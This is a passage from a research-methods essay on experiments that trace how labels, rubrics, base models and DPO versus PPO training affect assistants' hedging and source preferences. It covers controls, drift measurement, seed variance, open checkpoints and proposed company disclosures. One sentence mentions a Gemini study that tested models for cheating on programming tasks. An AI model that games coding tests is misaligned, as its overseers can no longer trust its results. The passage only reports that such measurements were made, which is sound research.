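Live search results change from day to day, which would spoil the comparison, so researchers could give every assistant the same saved pages or build a small artificial web. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026) describes a research agent that the Allen Institute for AI trained entirely in simulated search environments. Software generates these environments automatically, and researchers own them fully, so they could swap the names of two publishers and leave everything else on the pages unchanged.

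### Controls

Some of the change in an assistant may come from the extra training itself. To measure that, researchers can train assistants on the same pairs with shuffled labels, so that the hedged answer wins about half the time regardless of the evidence. Training one for each combination of base model, algorithm and seed would add 12 assistants. If an assistant trained on shuffled labels also hedged less than before, the labels could not have caused that change.

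A fair comparison of DPO and PPO has to account for how far each one moves the model. Both have a setting, β, that is supposed to control this, but equal values don't produce equal movement. Bhatia and colleagues think PPO preserved the earlier stances because of its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a smaller β allowed more drift. With DPO they report the opposite, less drift at smaller values, although in theory a smaller β should give the data more influence. Researchers can measure the movement directly:

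distance = average over the tuned model's answers of log(P_tuned(answer) / P_start(answer))

An answer whose probability rises from 2% to 4% contributes log 2, or 0.69. Researchers could save checkpoints throughout training and compare a DPO model and a PPO model at the same distance from their common starting point. This would work better than dividing each model's change in hedging by its distance, because for small changes the distance grows roughly with the square of the change.

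The experimenters should also report the results at the end of ordinary training. If PPO doesn't change hedging because it changes almost nothing, the algorithms do differ as developers use them, but that doesn't mean PPO has a particular effect on hedging.

Behaviours like these can vary considerably between training seeds. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, some seeds produced cognitive biases close to zero, while others produced much larger ones from the same data. If hedging varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, a comparison of two combinations with three seeds each would have a standard error of 3.3 points. The average effect of the labeller would have a standard error of only 0.9 points, because it compares 36 assistants with 36 others. This precision is the main practical advantage of running all the combinations, since every assistant contributes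 to the estimate for every factor.

### What the design would miss

All the assistants learn from the same example answers, so the study can't measure the effect of those answers, which may be large. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on example answers largely set their models' stances. Models trained on the WildChat dataset, where 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral, became more neutral. Those trained on the Alpaca dataset, where 67% were supportive, tended to become more supportive.

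A small additional experiment could test this for hedging by using two sets of examples with the same facts, one that hedges doubtful claims and one that doesn't. A third set, of answers a model had revised to follow the explicit rubric, would cover the first stage of constitution-based training. Without this third set, the study could find that AI labels and written principles have little effect during preference training but miss a large effect of the same principles one stage earlier.

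Another difficulty is that a base model may already have learned the habits of older assistants from AI-written text in its pretraining data. This is one reason to use Olmo 3, since researchers can search its training data for such text. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) announces the release of the whole development process, with the means to trace the models back to their training data. Meta has not published the pretraining text of Llama 3.1.

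Removing such text may not remove the habits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that filtering out fine-tuning examples with an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly, though that result may not hold for pretraining. A direct test would be to continue pretraining two copies of one model, one on data that includes AI-written text and the other on the same data without it. Ai2's *Olmicro*, a collection of five small base models, would suit this test because it includes every intermediate checkpoint and the full training state, which researchers need to resume training partway through.

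The proposed assistants are also much smaller than commercial ones. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, the difference between the Llama and Gemma families mostly grew with model size, so a study of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models could underestimate the base model's influence. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, points out that training models of several sizes with one recipe gives researchers a controlled way to study how models learn. The Olmicro models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which is enough to look for a trend with size but not to predict how a very large model would behave. Repeating the worked example's four combinations on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would be a better check and would need only a few extra runs.

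With only two base models, the study could show that Olmo and Llama respond differently to the same labels, but not how much base models differ in general.

### Cheaper: testing published checkpoints

A team that can't afford to train 72 assistants could test existing models. Ai2 released checkpoints, datasets and tools for every stage of Olmo 3 (InfoQ, 2025). According to Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, the base model goes through general pretraining, further training on targeted data, and training on long texts, followed by fine-tuning on example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. Researchers could run all nine tests after each stage and would pay only for the testing. The Tülu 3 line also has public checkpoints after each stage of post-training.

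Testing a model after each training stage would show when a behaviour appears. If the share of hedged answers fell from 40% to 15% during fine-tuning and then stayed there, later preference training could not have caused the fall in that model. The test wouldn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the training procedure.

Because the data are open, a researcher could also run an experiment by taking the checkpoint from just before the fall and repeating that one stage with altered data. For example, they could remove the hedges from half of the example answers or reverse the labels on the hedge pairs. With three seeds for each version of the data, this would take perhaps six runs.

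Checkpoints from within a stage would also be useful, particularly early ones. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on WildChat, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, and most of the change happened in about the first 9% of training steps. If checkpoints were saved only after each quarter of training, the first would come after most of the change had already happened.

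Training only reward models, and no assistants, would also save money. With two base models, six sets of labels and three seeds, this would take 36 fairly small runs. Christian and colleagues trained their reward models with LoRA, which is cheaper than full training, and have published their code. The experiment would show whether the labeller, the rubric and the base model affect how reward models score hedges and sources. It would not test DPO or measure how much of the effect reaches an assistant.

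### What companies could disclose

Only a commercial model's developer can run these tests on its intermediate versions. For example, in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a Google DeepMind team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Google's usual example answers, then compared them with the finished products. The fine-tuned models and the products behaved very similarly in tests of moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating on programming tasks, and on 50,000 real user prompts. The team had not expected this, and it warns against applying the result to other companies' models.

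The comparison did not include hedging or source preferences. It also doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning affected the new model indirectly. If earlier Gemini models wrote some of the example answers, the new model could have learned from those answers anything the earlier models had learned through reinforcement learning. Still, a company can publish this kind of comparison without releasing any weights or training data.

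Several other disclosures would help outsiders to interpret differences between products:

- the results of the source, hedge and readability tests after each stage of training, with the variation between seeds if the company has more than one run;
- the parts of the labelling guidelines that deal with sources, certainty and style, and whether people or models applied them;
- the model from which the reward model started, because two reward models can learn different things from the same labels;
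- the system prompt and search settings used in any published test, with a dated record of later changes to the product.

A small labelling experiment might be the most informative thing a company could disclose. The company could take 2,000 stored pairs that differ only in a hedge and have its workers and its AI labeller each judge every pair both with and without the written principles. At Lambert's prices, the 4,000 human labels would cost between $4,000 and $40,000. The experiment would give the company its own version of the four percentages in the worked example, which it could publish separately for claims that turned out to be right and those that turned out to be wrong.
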